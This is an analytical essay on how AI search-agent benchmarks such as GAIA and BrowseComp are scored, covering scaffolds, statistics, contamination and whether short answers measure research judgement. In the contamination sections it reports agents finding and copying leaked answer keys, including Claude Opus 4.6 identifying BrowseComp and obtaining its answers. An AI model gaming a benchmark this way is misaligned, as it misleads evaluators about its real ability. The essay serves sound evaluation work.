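OpenRouter also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the same search engine, Perplexity:

| Maximum turns | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
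| 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% |

Sol leads by about ten points with one turn, the two are roughly level with five, and Opus 5 leads by almost seven with 25, so someone could support either model by picking a single row of this table.

A low turn limit penalizes agents that don't save a step for answering, so the one-turn scores partly measure something other than search. In one example that OpenRouter publishes, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, used its only turn on two broad searches and stopped without giving an answer.

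More turns also cost more. Opus 5 cost $0.51 per question with five turns and $0.99 with 25. DeepSeek V4 Flash with 25 turns scored 77.0% on 100 questions at less than eight cents each, which was better than Opus 5 with five turns for about a seventh of the price.

### Memory, prompts and dates

A long search produces more text than fits in a model's context window, so the scaffold has to discard or shorten some of it, and the choice of method can change the score a lot. Steel.dev, which maintains a list of published BrowseComp results, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 78.6% with a strategy that discards the accumulated context and 69.0% with one that condenses it. The difference was much smaller for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored 91.2% when the scaffold compressed its context at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% when it had a million tokens and no compression.

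A single line in the prompt can also affect a score. The prompt for AssistantBench, another set of web tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed for these tasks but didn't answer, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

These choices probably explain much of the gap between developers' results and those of outside researchers:

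| Model | Developer's score | Outside researchers' score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.4% | 61.5% (Liu and Zhu) |
| GLM 5.1 | 79.3% | 64.0% (Liu and Zhu) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 72.1% (*LiveBrowseComp*) |

The developers' figures are from Steel.dev's list. Liu and Zhu used only 200 questions, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps of 15 and 22 points. DeepSeek tested its model in maximum reasoning mode, and GLM's developer used context management. Developers have good reasons to use the setup that suits their model best, while outside researchers usually want one setup that works for all the models they compare. Both scores are valid, but the developer's is closer to a best case.

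The date matters because both the web and the model behind a name can change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Services that resell access to models may also supply a compressed version by default. During their tests, OpenAI removed an option from its programming interface, and several scaffolds stopped working. If a scaffold fails without an error message, the model looks worse than it is.

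### Scores since launch

In GAIA's first results, from 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15% with plugins, which let it browse and run code. The 15% depended on human choices as well as the model and its plugins, because Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins for each task by hand. They called the result an estimate of what GPT-4 could do if it selected plugins well by itself.

By June 2026, the most accurate agent on one independent leaderboard had reached 79.2%. Zhao and colleagues reported 96.9%, but only on their subset of 64 questions. These scores can't be treated as a trend because they come from different questions, graders and scaffolds.

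BrowseComp has a better record, because developers have mostly run the full set and published one main score for each model. The table lists some of these scores. All the 2026 scores are from single-agent runs.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | 51.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
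| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the last two figures, along with 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. According to Steel.dev, the score for Opus 5 matches the one in Anthropic's system card. Scores rose very fast until the spring of 2026 and have risen slowly since, by 1.4 points between April and September.

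GPT-6 Astra missed only about 108 of the 1,266 questions, and some of those misses are probably due to wrong answer keys. Scores therefore have little room left to rise, even if agents are still improving at search.

Release announcements still routinely include BrowseComp scores. Anthropic reported them for Claude Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, as did Moonshot AI for Kimi K3 and Thinking Machines for Inkling. In late September, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, a model with only 27 billion parameters that can take up to 1,500 turns per question. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes BrowseComp but not GAIA or FRAMES. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models in November (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026; Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so 91.5% may no longer be the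 best single-agent score.

### The same models in two scaffolds

Measuring how much the scaffold contributes requires running the same model in more than one scaffold, which researchers had rarely done systematically. Kapoor and colleagues searched for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and nine models, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of the models in the same scaffold. They built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to fill this gap, with 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000.

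For GAIA, HAL used 165 of the public questions and two scaffolds: its own Generalist Agent, which has general tools, and Open Deep Research, an open-source agent built for web research. The leaderboard's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, had 23 entries by January 2026. These entries cover ten models but list them under 14 names, because some models were run at more than one reasoning setting. "High" after the name of a Claude model means that it could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning.

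The table shows the four cases in which the page identifies the scaffold. Costs are for all 165 questions.

| Model and setting | Generalist Agent | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, High | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini, Low | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
| o4-mini, High | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $5 | 28.5% | $13 |

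The same Claude 3.7 Sonnet model answered 106 questions correctly in one scaffold and 59 in the other, at nearly the same cost. For o4-mini at its high setting, accuracy was nearly the same in both scaffolds, but one cost three times as much as the other.

Five more models have two entries each. Across all nine pairs, the gap between scaffolds ranges from 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 to 28.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at High, with a median of 10.3. The median gap is larger than many of the differences between models that people look for on leaderboards.

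Ignoring the settings can be just as misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an entry at 64.2% with High reasoning and two without it, at 56.4% and 37.0%. The setting probably accounts for much less than the 27-point gap between the highest and lowest of these. For o4-mini, the high setting lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the Generalist Agent and raised it by 7.9 in Open Deep Research. Across all their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

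Claude Opus 4 reached 64.8%, but its successor, Opus 4.1, has no entry above 28.5%. A poor fit between the model and the scaffold seems a much more likely explanation than an update that more than halved the model's ability.

HAL's cost figures also affect how to interpret the top of its table. Opus 4 at High came first with 107 correct answers for $666, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet at High came second with 106 for $122. The one extra correct answer cost $543, and another run could easily have reversed the order.

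These are all 2025 models, and current ones may be less sensitive to their scaffolds. But the large gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores in 2026 suggest that scaffolds still affect scores.

### Getting the same question right twice

Each entry in HAL's accuracy table comes from a single run, so it doesn't show whether an agent would answer the same questions correctly again. Suppose two agents each score 60%. The first answers the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly every time, while the second has a 60% chance on every question. With repeated runs, you could learn which questions to give the first agent, but you couldn't be sure the second would answer any particular question correctly.

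If an agent has probability p of answering a question correctly, two independent runs agree on whether the answer is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For the second agent this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. For the first agent it is 100%.

HAL has since measured this for 15 agents on GAIA. Its reliability page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, gives each agent an outcome consistency between 0 and 1, which is higher when repeated runs of a question have the same result. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, and the least accurate, at 12.9%, both have a consistency of 0.84, because repeatedly failing the same question also counts as consistent.

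Agents with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. One agent scored 68.5% with a consistency of 0.84, and another scored 62.8% with a consistency of 0.60. The difference in consistency may matter more than the gap of about six points in accuracy to someone who plans to run an agent once and use the answer.

The most accurate agent also does not have the most informative confidence scores. HAL reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate agent scored 0.57, and the one with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.80. If you could check only the low-confidence answers by hand, you might well have fewer errors with the second agent.

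### One agent or several

A system can also divide the work among several copies of a model that search at the same time. Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 are 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for several. On 1,266 questions, that is 1,060 correct answers against 1,096. Steel.dev's notes give similar pairs for four newer models:

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Share of errors removed |
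|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |

Several agents did better than one in every case, though the benefit was much larger for Mythos 5 than for Sonnet 5. That benefit may come from a larger budget rather than from teamwork itself, since several agents can usually read more pages and use more tokens than one. OpenRouter's results show how much a larger budget can help a single agent. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of budget, researchers would have to give the single agent the same total budget as the team.

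A model's rank can depend on whether a leaderboard uses its single-agent or multi-agent score. Steel.dev ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first using the score of its four-agent configuration, which has its own row. It ranks Mythos 5 tied for ninth using its single-agent score, but Mythos 5 would be first by its multi-agent score.

### Several tries at each question

Some papers report pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N graded answers matches the key. This differs from a multi-agent system's score, because a multi-agent system has to submit a single answer for grading.

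If an agent has probability p of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An agent that is right 60% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, although the agent itself hasn't improved. A user who gets three different answers and has no answer key doesn't know which one to believe.

The formula assumes that every question is equally hard, so it gives the highest possible pass@N for a given average accuracy. An agent with a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half still averages 60% on one try, but its pass@3 is 1 − (0.1³ + 0.7³) ÷ 2 ≈ 83%. If an agent always gets the same 60% of questions right, its pass@3 is also 60%.

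Researchers who have more than N runs can estimate pass@N without wasting any. If an agent got a question right in c of n runs, the probability that a random selection of N runs includes a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, N) ÷ C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers in five runs, pass@3 for that question is 1 − 1 ÷ 10 = 90%. The final figure is the average over all questions.

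A user who runs three attempts without an answer key can get something closer to a majority vote. If each independent attempt has a 60% chance of being right, at least two of three are right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. That is a modest gain for three times as many attempts, though voting can do somewhat better if the wrong answers rarely agree. The chance that all three are right is only 21.6%.

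| Measure for an agent that is right 60% of the time | Result with three tries |
|---|---|
| At least one right (pass@3) | 93.6% |
| Majority right | 64.8% |
| All three right | 21.6% |

Pass@N is useful for showing whether an agent can produce a correct answer in N attempts, which is why *LiveBrowseComp* allowed four attempts when it tested what models could recall without searching. HAL publishes a related figure, the share of GAIA questions that at least one agent on its leaderboard has solved, as a sign of how close the benchmark is to saturation. But a pass@3 score shouldn't be listed in the same column as single-attempt accuracy.

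### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written. Another sample would have produced a slightly different score, and so might another run on the same questions. For an agent with accuracy p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, small subset | 60 | 50% | ±12.7 points |
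| GAIA, public questions | 165 | 75% | ±6.6 |
| GAIA, withheld questions | 300 | 75% | ±4.9 |
| FRAMES | 824 | 75% | ±3.0 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 85% | ±2.0 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 91.5% | ±1.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Scores on individual GAIA levels are especially hard to compare because the public set has only 26 questions at Level 3. In HAL's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at High beat Opus 4 at High on Level 3 by 57.7% to 42.3%, a difference of only four correct answers (15 against 11).

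Averaging repeated runs reduces a score's margin of error, but only up to a point. The variance p(1 − p) comes partly from randomness in how the agent behaves on each question and partly from differences in difficulty between questions. If an agent has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and 30% on the rest, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from the agent's behaviour and 0.09 from the choice of questions. On 165 questions, one run has a margin of ±7.5 points. Averaging a very large number of runs removes the randomness in the agent's behaviour and leaves a margin of ±4.6 points, which only more questions can reduce.

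Researchers often use fewer questions to save money. If they choose the subset at random, the score is noisier but not biased. A random 60 of GAIA's 165 public questions would estimate the full score to within about 10 points. If they leave out questions with images or files, the remaining ones test fewer skills, and no calculation can turn the result into a score for the whole set. Taking the first 100 questions, as Inspect Evals did for o1, is fine only if the order of the questions is unrelated to their difficulty.

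Three of OpenRouter's results show how the number of questions can affect a score's precision. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.9% with the search engine Parallel, 77.8% with Exa and 77.8% with OpenAI's own search. The Exa score is based on 1,241 questions and has a margin of about ±2.3 points, while the score for OpenAI's search is based on 99 and has a margin of about ±8.2. OpenAI's search could therefore be several points better or worse than Exa.

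### When a lead means something

The margin of error for the difference between two systems' scores is larger than the margin for either score, because both scores contain error. If two agents score about 75% on separate sets of 165 questions, one has to lead by more than about 9.3 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Two agents can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If there are m such questions and neither agent is better, each one is like a coin toss, and the lead in correct answers will usually be smaller than 1.96 × √m. When m is 100, a lead of 20 questions is just enough to be convincing.

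This needs question-by-question results, which developers rarely publish, but the totals are sometimes enough. The team of Opus 4.6 agents answered 36 more questions correctly than the single agent. That lead is convincing if there were fewer than about 337 questions that only one of the two got right. The single agent missed 206 questions and the team missed 170, so the condition holds if they missed at least 20 of the same questions. Two systems built on the same model almost certainly have far more failures in common, so the team's advantage is probably real.

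The same calculation gives a different result at the top of the BrowseComp table, where GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or about nine questions. That lead would be convincing only if their results differed on no more than about 21 questions, so Opus 5 would have to fail nearly all of the 108 questions that Astra failed. This is possible, because agents from different companies will all miss a question whose answer key is wrong. Without the results for each question, though, the two scores are best treated as a tie. Astra's 4.1-point lead over Fable 5 is large enough to be convincing even without those results.

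OpenAI also notes that the scores in its table are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the best of several runs favours lucky ones. If five effort settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 0.9 points above the true value on average, which is more than Astra's lead over Opus 5. The real bias is probably smaller, since the settings are tested on the same questions and aren't equally good.

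Long leaderboards have the same problem. If 15 agents each had a 75% chance of answering each of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly, the best and worst scores would differ by about 12 percentage points on average, and a reader would see a clear winner and loser among equally able agents.

Passing these tests shows only that one system beat another. To credit the model, you would want its lead to hold when both models use the same scaffold, retriever and budget, and preferably in a second scaffold too. OpenRouter's comparison of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meets the first condition at 25 turns, where Opus 5 leads by more than chance would easily explain, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads at one turn.

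## Answers that leak onto the web or into training data

An agent can also outscore others because it has seen the answers. Contamination is the exposure of benchmark questions or answers to the system under test, usually in one of two ways. In training contamination, the model's training data includes the questions and answers, and the model may recall them during the test. In search-time contamination, the agent's search returns a page that contains them.

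Removing the search tool puts an end to search-time contamination but leaves training contamination in place. Blocking the leaked page does the same.

Contamination differs from broad knowledge. A model that has read a newspaper profile of Oda Brennick, the imaginary mayor, might name her without searching, and could use what it read to answer other questions about her. A model that has memorized a BrowseComp answer key has learned something useful only on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* makes the same distinction, since broad knowledge can answer questions that never leaked. The distinction also applies to what an agent finds during the test. It has done its job if it finds Brennick's biography, but not if it finds a copy of the question with her name underneath.

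### Why one short string is enough

GAIA's astronaut question has an eleven-character answer, "White; 5876". An agent that finds this answer next to the question can skip the photograph, the nine flight records and the arithmetic. The grader receives only the final string, so it cannot distinguish a copied answer from a researched one.

Mialon and colleagues argue that contamination is easier to assess with exact answers than with multiple choice, because a model can pick the right option after faulty reasoning. This is a good argument about lucky guesses, but it doesn't help much with copying, which is in some ways easier with exact answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that websites sometimes list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order from the benchmark, which at first misled an agent that had found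 the answer. This can't happen with a short exact answer, because there are no options to reorder.

A leaked answer is also already in the right format, so an agent that copies "White; 5876" passes. An agent that does all the research still fails if it writes "White; 5,876".

### How GAIA's defences have held up

Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA to resist memorization. Answers had to be exact and weren't supposed to exist in plain text on the internet. Anyone with a record of the agent's steps could check whether it had done the work. The researchers also typed the questions into a search engine and found that the first page of results could reveal some Level 1 answers, but not the answers to harder questions. They withheld 300 of the 466 answers.

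The paper itself weakened the first defence by printing at least four questions with their answers, including the astronaut question. Hu and colleagues later reprinted the annotators' full solution to that question. Anyone can download the answers to all 166 public questions and repost them elsewhere.

The possibility of checking an agent's steps has helped less than it could have, because GAIA's score ignores them.

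Current models can also answer a fair number of GAIA questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools on GAIA and three other benchmarks, with four attempts per question. The lowest score across all models and benchmarks was 20.4%, so every model answered at least a fifth of the GAIA questions correctly at least once. The test can't show how much of this, if any, is due to leaked answers, because models also know more facts than they did in 2023 and a few GAIA questions are self-contained puzzles.

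The 300 withheld answers have probably leaked less, since no official copy has been published. But the questions are public, and anyone can solve one and post the answer.

If GAIA's answers leaked badly, people could write new questions, but at two hours each, replacing all 466 would take about 930 hours.

### Leaks in training data

Most of the evidence about training contamination comes from older, multiple-choice benchmarks. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched for test questions on the web and in the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found that between 1% and 47% of the questions were contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Models were generally much more accurate on contaminated questions from the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, but contamination made little difference on MMLU,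 a broad test of academic knowledge.

It is less clear how far these results apply to tests where the model has to write its own answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* tests this directly by training models on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of a mathematics benchmark. This gives much better evidence than comparing finished models, because the researchers know exactly what each model was trained on. Doing the same with a leading model would be very expensive.

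An easier method is to compare a model's scores on questions about events before and after its training data ends. If scores are lower on the later events, contamination is one possible reason. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues show in *Test of Time* that the pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model gave very different results from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. The lower scores on *LiveBrowseComp*'s recent questions therefore don't show that BrowseComp's answers leaked into training data.

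### The Scale AI study

Search-time contamination is easier to measure, because researchers can see which pages an agent retrieved. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they checked whether the agent had retrieved a page with the benchmark's name in its address from Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

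| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

In one run on Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, then found the official one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that instead.

On this exam, accuracy was higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, by about 20 points for Sonar Deep Research and more than 10 points for Sonar Pro. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the leaked pages had raised it.

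The effect on the overall score was small. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, overall accuracy falls by about half a percentage point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

The study could have missed leaks on other sites, since it looked only for Hugging Face addresses. To check for these, Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests later pages had helped. But some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and the filter could miss pages without recorded dates.

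The results also depend on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in the researchers' trials, so the 3% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The study also didn't test GAIA, FRAMES or BrowseComp, and Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp as a more suitable test for search agents.

### Finding a leak and benefiting from it

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three kinds of leak. An agent might get search results that point to a benchmark or exam site, open a page that contains the question, or open a page that also contains the answer. Only the last consistently helped the agent. They tested mostly on medical exams, whose questions appear on many revision sites and forums. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch found an explicit answer for about a quarter of the questions.

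Once the agent found a leaked answer, it usually adopted it. On another exam set, MedQA, its current answer was right 8% of the time when it found the leak and 90% one step later. This increase overstates the benefit of the leak, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer. The agent scored 89% on MedQA without search, so it might have got many of these questions right anyway.

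A high leak rate can have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only two points, including any gain from leaked answers.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 medical and biological questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which the researchers detected no leak of any kind (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, so copying those answers can account for at most two of the four percentage points. The rest may be because the 77 questions were harder on average.

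### What agents' logs contain

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to review the logs of agents on several benchmarks. They identified eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent had found the official answer, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. These cases show that agents find leaked answers in ordinary testing, but they don't provide a rate for GAIA because Kapoor and colleagues didn't review its logs in this way.

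The review also found a leak in an agent's prompt, rather than in training or search. The researchers had run TAU-bench, a customer service test, with an agent from the benchmark's official repository, and some of the worked examples in its prompt were actual test questions. They had to discard the runs, which had cost about $1,000.

### The correction to Claude Opus 4.6's scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows unusually clearly how leaks affected a BrowseComp score. In March 2026, a month after the model's release, Anthropic reported results from an improved method for detecting what it calls "unintended solutions". For the multi-agent version, the method flagged 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266.

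Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| System | Newly flagged | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again; 8 still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again; 5 still right | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |

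All of these changes are smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points for a BrowseComp score in this range. For Opus 4.6, both versions lost three questions, so the several-agent version's lead didn't change.

Rerunning a flagged question is fairer than marking it wrong. The two multi-agent systems still answered 13 of their 22 flagged questions correctly once the leak was removed. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the Opus questions wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.87 points instead of 0.24. The corrected single-agent scores may therefore be slightly too low. However, the new method found leaks that the old one missed, and both may have missed others.

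The problem matters even though the numbers are small. Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp as the test it was taking and obtained the answers, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. An agent that did this routinely could score far above its real ability.

Repeated testing can also leave clues on the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about Anthropic's findings, explains that some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages. When an agent searches such a site, parts of the question or the agent's guesses can end up in a page's address, where later agents may find them. Even if the page doesn't contain the answer, it could steer a later agent towards a candidate answer or a way of splitting up the question.

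### What each remedy costs

None of the usual remedies deals with every kind of leak.

| Remedy | Leaks in training | Leaks during search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | No effect | Stops those on known pages |
| Fixed document collection | No effect | Stops them if the collection has no copy of the answers |
| Withheld answers | Makes them less likely | Makes them less likely |
| Fresh questions | Prevents them at first | Prevents them at first |
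| Log review | Rarely detects them | Detects many of them afterwards |

A blocklist of pages with leaked answers is easy to apply, but someone has to find those pages first. Users must request access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found open copies that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data and exclude it. Blocking whole sites catches more copies but can remove evidence that agents need to answer the questions. For instance, AssistantBench answers turned up on arXiv, but Mialon and colleagues name arXiv as a source for GAIA questions, so an agent that can't open it may be unable to answer some of them without a leaked answer.

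Blocking pages by date doesn't fully solve this either. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that search engines' date filters aren't reliable enough to test forecasts of past events, and recommends better safeguards or frozen copies of the web.

A fixed collection of pages, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, lets researchers control every page the agent can find, but the agent is no longer tested on the live web. Researchers still have to check whether the collection contains leaked answers. Valyu's research agent, which seems to use restricted or curated sources, found no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical abstracts in the PubMed database.

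Withholding the answers is probably the best protection for a benchmark that many people will use for years. But users have to trust whoever holds the key, and mistakes in the key are harder to find. Outside researchers could audit BrowseComp-Plus because they had its answers, but they can't audit the 300 GAIA questions whose answers are withheld. Withholding answers also makes a benchmark less convenient to use, which helps explain why so many papers use the GAIA questions with public answers instead.

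Writing new questions is the only one of these remedies that also deals with what models already know, but it takes a lot of work. Three people tried to solve each *LiveBrowseComp* question, and the researchers dropped any that were solved within 30 minutes. For the 335 questions that survived, this check alone must have taken about 500 person-hours (335 × 3 × 0.5), not counting the writing, the other checks or the rejected questions. The benchmark is now on Hugging Face, so its questions will gradually lose their advantage as new models train on newer data.

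Reviewing logs can catch a leak on a page that nobody thought to block. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript. People then checked the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. An improved review later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On a set of medical questions that people had checked, Wang and colleagues' detector flagged only real leaks but found just 83% of them.

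Outsiders often can't do this kind of review because commercial research agents tend to show only a summary and a list of the pages they visited. Han and colleagues want developers of open-source agents to publish complete logs so that others can look for leaks, but they warn that published logs can spread benchmark questions and answers further. Giving logs to auditors on request, instead of posting them where search engines can index them, would avoid most of this risk.

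## The argument that research needs judgement a short answer cannot test

Even with a correct answer key, a fair grader and no leaks, a high score on BrowseComp might not mean that an agent is good at research. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Many research requests have no single short answer.
2. The quality of a response to such a request depends on framing the question, weighing sources, selecting what matters and stating doubt.
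3. A final-answer score doesn't register these kinds of judgement.
4. Skill at short answers doesn't reliably carry over to them.

If all four premises are true, a short-answer score is weak evidence of research ability. The last premise matters most, because a test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't include. A vocabulary test can predict essay marks if people who know more words tend to write better essays. BrowseComp could likewise predict the quality of an agent's reports, even if no user ever asked a question like those in BrowseComp.

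### What people ask for

Most people who use a model with web search don't seem to want a single fact. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues describe 24,069 conversations they collected in seven weeks on a public website, where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and voted for the response they preferred. GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts by purpose, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 150 (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups. The rest mostly asked for things like an analysis, a recommendation or a synthesis of information.

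Even the lookups don't look much like BrowseComp questions. They averaged 17 words, about the same as a SimpleQA question, while BrowseComp questions average 103. People who want a fact apparently don't often provide a long list of clues.

Researchers' requests can be even less definite. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 200,000 queries to two tools from the Allen Institute for AI, one that finds papers and one that writes literature summaries with citations. Some users wanted a fact, such as the four core concepts of a particular theory. Others asked for gaps in existing research, help interpreting their own experimental results, or a complete methods section for a journal article.

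Simple queries were still the most common, and many were just keywords, such as "GLP-1 and diabetes". That query has no short answer, and the tool has to infer whether the user wants to know how the drugs work, how safe they are or what they cost. Fewer than half of the queries set any explicit condition, whereas BrowseComp questions consist almost entirely of conditions.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) used a language model to pick out real user queries that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a written report, and found 44,019. This is good evidence of demand for such reports, but it doesn't show what share of all requests need one, because the count includes only those that do.

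The exact shares would probably differ elsewhere, because some of Search Arena's visitors may have been trying out the models rather than doing real work, and people who visit a literature tool already want literature. But the premise requires only "many", not an exact share, and Mialon and colleagues largely accept it when they concede that real users ask vaguer questions than GAIA's.

A better objection is that open-ended requests break down into questions with short answers. To advise a town on congestion charging, an agent has to find out how much traffic fell in similar towns, what their schemes cost to run and how much drivers paid. Someone could check each answer, and an agent that gets them wrong can't give good advice, which is a good reason to care about short answers. But the town's request doesn't list these questions. The agent has to choose them, and if it chooses the wrong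 ones, its report can answer them all correctly and still give bad advice.

### Where the judgement comes in

Suppose two agents read the same ten sources and write reports for that town, and every sentence in both reports is true. The first agent opens with a history of road pricing, mentions that traffic fell by 20% in a similar town, and recommends a charge.

The second agent finds that nearly all the town's queues form at one junction, so it compares a charge with rebuilding the junction. It traces the 20% figure to the company that sold the cameras and instead uses an independent count, which found a 12% fall. It leaves out the history and starts with the two facts most likely to change the council's decision. It also warns that a tram line opened in the same year as the charge, so nobody knows how much of the 12% fall the charge caused.

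A fact-checker who went through the reports sentence by sentence would pass both, but the second would be far more useful to the council.

A model can also be better at one of these kinds of judgement than at another. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research ideas in political science with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies than the scholar had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This supports the idea that framing a question is a separate skill from working out how to answer it. It also counts against any claim that models have no judgement, since designing a study takes plenty of it and a leading scholar's choice of questions is hard to improve on.

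The most serious objection to this premise is that people don't agree on what good judgement looks like. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts assess 100 pairs of responses, the experts agreed with the original users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of about 0.36.

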